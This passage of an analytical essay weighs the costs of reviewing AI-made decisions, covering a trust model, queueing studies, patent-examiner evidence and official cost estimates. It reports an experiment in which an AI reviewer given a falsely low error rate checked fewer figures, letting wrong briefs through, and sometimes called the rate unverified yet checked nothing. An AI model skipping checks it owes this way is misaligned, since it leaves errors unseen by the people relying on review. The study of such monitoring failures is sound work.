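The model also quantifies the time lost by trusting a system too much. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes. A reviewer who thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it really does appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes.

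Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers rather than people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs containing nine figures each. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of cases it checked either everything or nothing. In another test, 30% of briefs contained an error, but the reviewer was told that only 3% did. It checked about seven fewer figures per brief than when it knew the true rate, and the share of briefs that went out with a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%.

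The experiment supports the claim that misplaced trust makes review faster and worse for this model, but the claim remains a prediction for human reviewers. The experiment could not test whether a better system leaves the number of errors that escape review unchanged, because checking all nine figures caught every error.

### Why faster output can mean longer waits

Lijo's model assigns the same cost to every minute of checking. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, argue that this is wrong for a fixed team of experts, which can't add hours on demand. Each extra case delays every case behind it, and this delay costs more when the queue is longer.

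In one model of human review, the best policy sends fewer borderline cases to reviewers as the queue grows, and more as the AI becomes less reliable. These adjustments conflict if the AI becomes less reliable during a busy week. When workload and unreliability are together high enough, no policy can maintain safety standards and keep the queue from growing indefinitely.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show how AI can reduce the average work per case but make people wait longer. For a single reviewer, a standard formula gives the average wait before work on a case starts:

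wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + v) ÷ 2 × average time per case

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time already taken up, and v measures how much cases vary in length. Variation matters because one very long case delays everyone behind it.

In their example, a case done by hand takes about an hour. With AI, the draft is almost instant and a person checks it in half an hour. But in 15% of cases an error gets through and the case comes back, needing a further 2 hours 20 minutes on average. The formula gives these waits:

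| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average work per case | 60 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Variation (v) | 0.10 | 1.25 |
| Wait with 6 cases every 10 hours | 50 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Wait with 9 cases every 10 hours | 5.0 hours | 3.1 hours |

AI lengthens the wait when the reviewer has time to spare, because the occasional long repair outweighs the nine minutes saved on an average case. When the reviewer is almost overloaded, any time saved is valuable, so AI shortens the wait. The wait is the same with or without AI at about 7.6 cases every 10 hours.

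This comparison assumes the number of cases stays the same. If faster drafting leads people to submit 10 cases every 10 hours instead of 6, the wait with AI rises to 5.4 hours, more than six times the original wait by hand.

AI can help an overloaded team keep up only if checking its work and later fixing its mistakes take less time in total than doing the work by hand. Suppose 11 cases arrive every 10 hours, one more than the reviewer can handle manually. At least 61% of the cases would have to go through the AI to keep the queue from growing without limit.

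A long queue also gives reviewers a reason to check less. In another of their examples, risky drafts become more common and the queue gets longer. The best policy is then to skip any draft with less than a 33% chance of error, up from 11%. The reviewer checks less because the other cases can't wait, not because she has misjudged the AI. This can look like automation bias, but training her to be more sceptical wouldn't help much.

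These papers model delay rather than measuring it in a real office, and the numbers in their examples are illustrative. An agency could test the argument by recording all the staff time spent on each case, including any work after the case comes back.

### Patent examiners with less time

Evidence from the US Patent Office suggests that reviewers with less time approve more applications. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) studied 1.4 million applications, which the office generally assigns at random to examiners within a technical field. Each promotion cuts the time an examiner has for an application by about 10% to 15%. An examiner of AI patents has 45.1 hours per application at one of the lower grades and 23.4 hours at the top grade.

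Frakes and Wasserman followed the same patent examiners through their promotions, controlling for years of experience. As the examiners' time per application fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. The examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare.

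A higher grant rate doesn't prove that the extra patents were invalid, since experienced examiners might recognise good applications faster. But owners were generally less likely to renew these patents, and later patents were less likely to cite them, which suggests lower quality. All the promotions cut review time, but only the two highest also reduce supervision of the examiner's work.

The examiners were checking human inventors' applications, not AI outputs, but their work had a similar default to that of the benefits agency's caseworkers. A patent examiner has to grant an application unless they find a reason to refuse it, and a caseworker lets a finding stand unless they find a reason to override it. Lack of time therefore favours approval in both jobs. If refusal were the default, haste would probably produce more refusals.

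Giving reviewers more time can also save money later. Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, found that patent examiners' current time limits lead them to grant low-quality patents on minor features of drugs. Frakes and Wasserman count lower litigation costs among the gains from giving examiners more time, and an agency that looks only at its review budget will miss such savings.

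### Official estimates

Governments have published little about what human review costs. California's privacy agency projected that its new regulations would cost businesses $4.8 billion over ten years, down from $10 billion for an earlier version, according to IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules*. That figure covers the whole package, including cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, and doesn't separate out the cost of human review.

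The California Privacy Protection Agency attributed the lower figure to changes in the rules. One change, described in its statement of reasons, excluded uses that include human involvement. The estimate therefore fell at least partly because the rules cover fewer uses, and the drop doesn't show that review itself became cheaper.

The agency put the benefits at $282 billion, mostly from crime that the audits and risk assessments would prevent. The business group CalChamber (2025) called the analysis of the effects on jobs and businesses "paper-thin". Neither the $282 billion nor the $4.8 billion is much help in judging whether a human reviewer is worth the money.

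The California rules may also let some businesses offer people an appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can reverse the result, instead of an opt-out from automated decisions, according to the National Law Review. Many businesses may find appeals cheap to offer, since so few people appeal.

In its 2026 impact assessment, the UK's ICO estimates that reading its draft guidance on automated decisions will cost each organisation £111, or about £4.9 million across the roughly 44,000 businesses it thinks use automated decision-making. It lists fairness testing, record keeping and handling people's requests as continuing costs but gives no figures for them, or for review itself. It reasons that most of these costs come from the law, not from its guidance.

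In a government survey cited by the ICO, 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking, so many already bear the cost of review. To produce a useful estimate, officials would need to ask these organisations how many minutes they spend on review and how many errors they find. They would also need to include the cost of too little review, such as the compensation Australia had to pay after Robodebt.

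### Ways to cut the cost

Making outputs easier to check is the most promising option, because it can save time and catch more errors. Suppose putting the payslips on the benefits agency's first screen halved the average time to find an error. Caseworkers could then catch 60% of errors in 10 minutes, or 84% in 20. In 20-minute reviews of the riskiest 20,000 findings, they would catch 2,352 errors instead of 1,680.

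The agency would have to pay for the redesign. A caseworker who sees two matching payslips might not ask whether a third is missing.

AI-assisted checking is much cheaper per case. Lijo's experiment used 564 AI sessions, worth $9.27 at list prices, or less than two cents each. A benefits file may be much longer than a financial brief, but even at 50 times the price per session, an AI check would cost under a dollar, compared with £15 for a caseworker's review.

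The agency could use a second AI system to read the 80,000 findings that its caseworkers never open. Suppose it flags half of the 1,200 wrong ones and 1% of the correct ones. Caseworkers would get 1,388 more files, which would cost about £21,000 to review. They would catch 360 more errors, worth £720,000 to claimants. The team has time for only about 1,000 of these files, so the agency would need to pay for extra hours.

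The gain depends on the second system noticing errors that the first one missed. If both systems misread late wages in the same way, the second might flag only 5% of the wrong findings, and caseworkers would catch 36 more errors instead of 360. The second system would still be worth the money, but the agency would be seriously mistaken to take its approval as proof that the other findings were correct.

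An AI reviewer can also rely too much on another system, as the reviewer in Lijo's experiment did. It was warned to treat the stated error rate as unverified, but in 26 of 40 reviews it described the rate that way and then checked nothing. Leaving the rate out of the reviewer's instructions might work better.

Adding an AI check isn't always worthwhile either. Lijo compared a cheaper model plus an AI reviewer with a stronger model working alone. Neither setup let any errors through, but the one with the reviewer cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

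An AI checker can save human reviewers a lot of time, because people can measure its error rate on a sample without repeating all of its work. Naito objects that AI can't solve the shortage of reviewers, because a system that makes mistakes needs checking too. That is a good reason not to let AI replace the person who answers for a decision.

Sampling saves the most time. Reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen findings instead of 20,000 risky ones saves the agency £285,000 but catches only about 24 errors instead of 1,680. The agency can use the sample to decide whether the other findings need review.

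Under Lijo's model, an organisation should audit about 3 ÷ q† drafts and find no errors before it stops checking a type of work. The benefits agency would need to audit about 370 findings. At its current error rate of 4%, it would almost certainly find an error long before then and have to continue reviewing. If it did pass, it should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the AI model.
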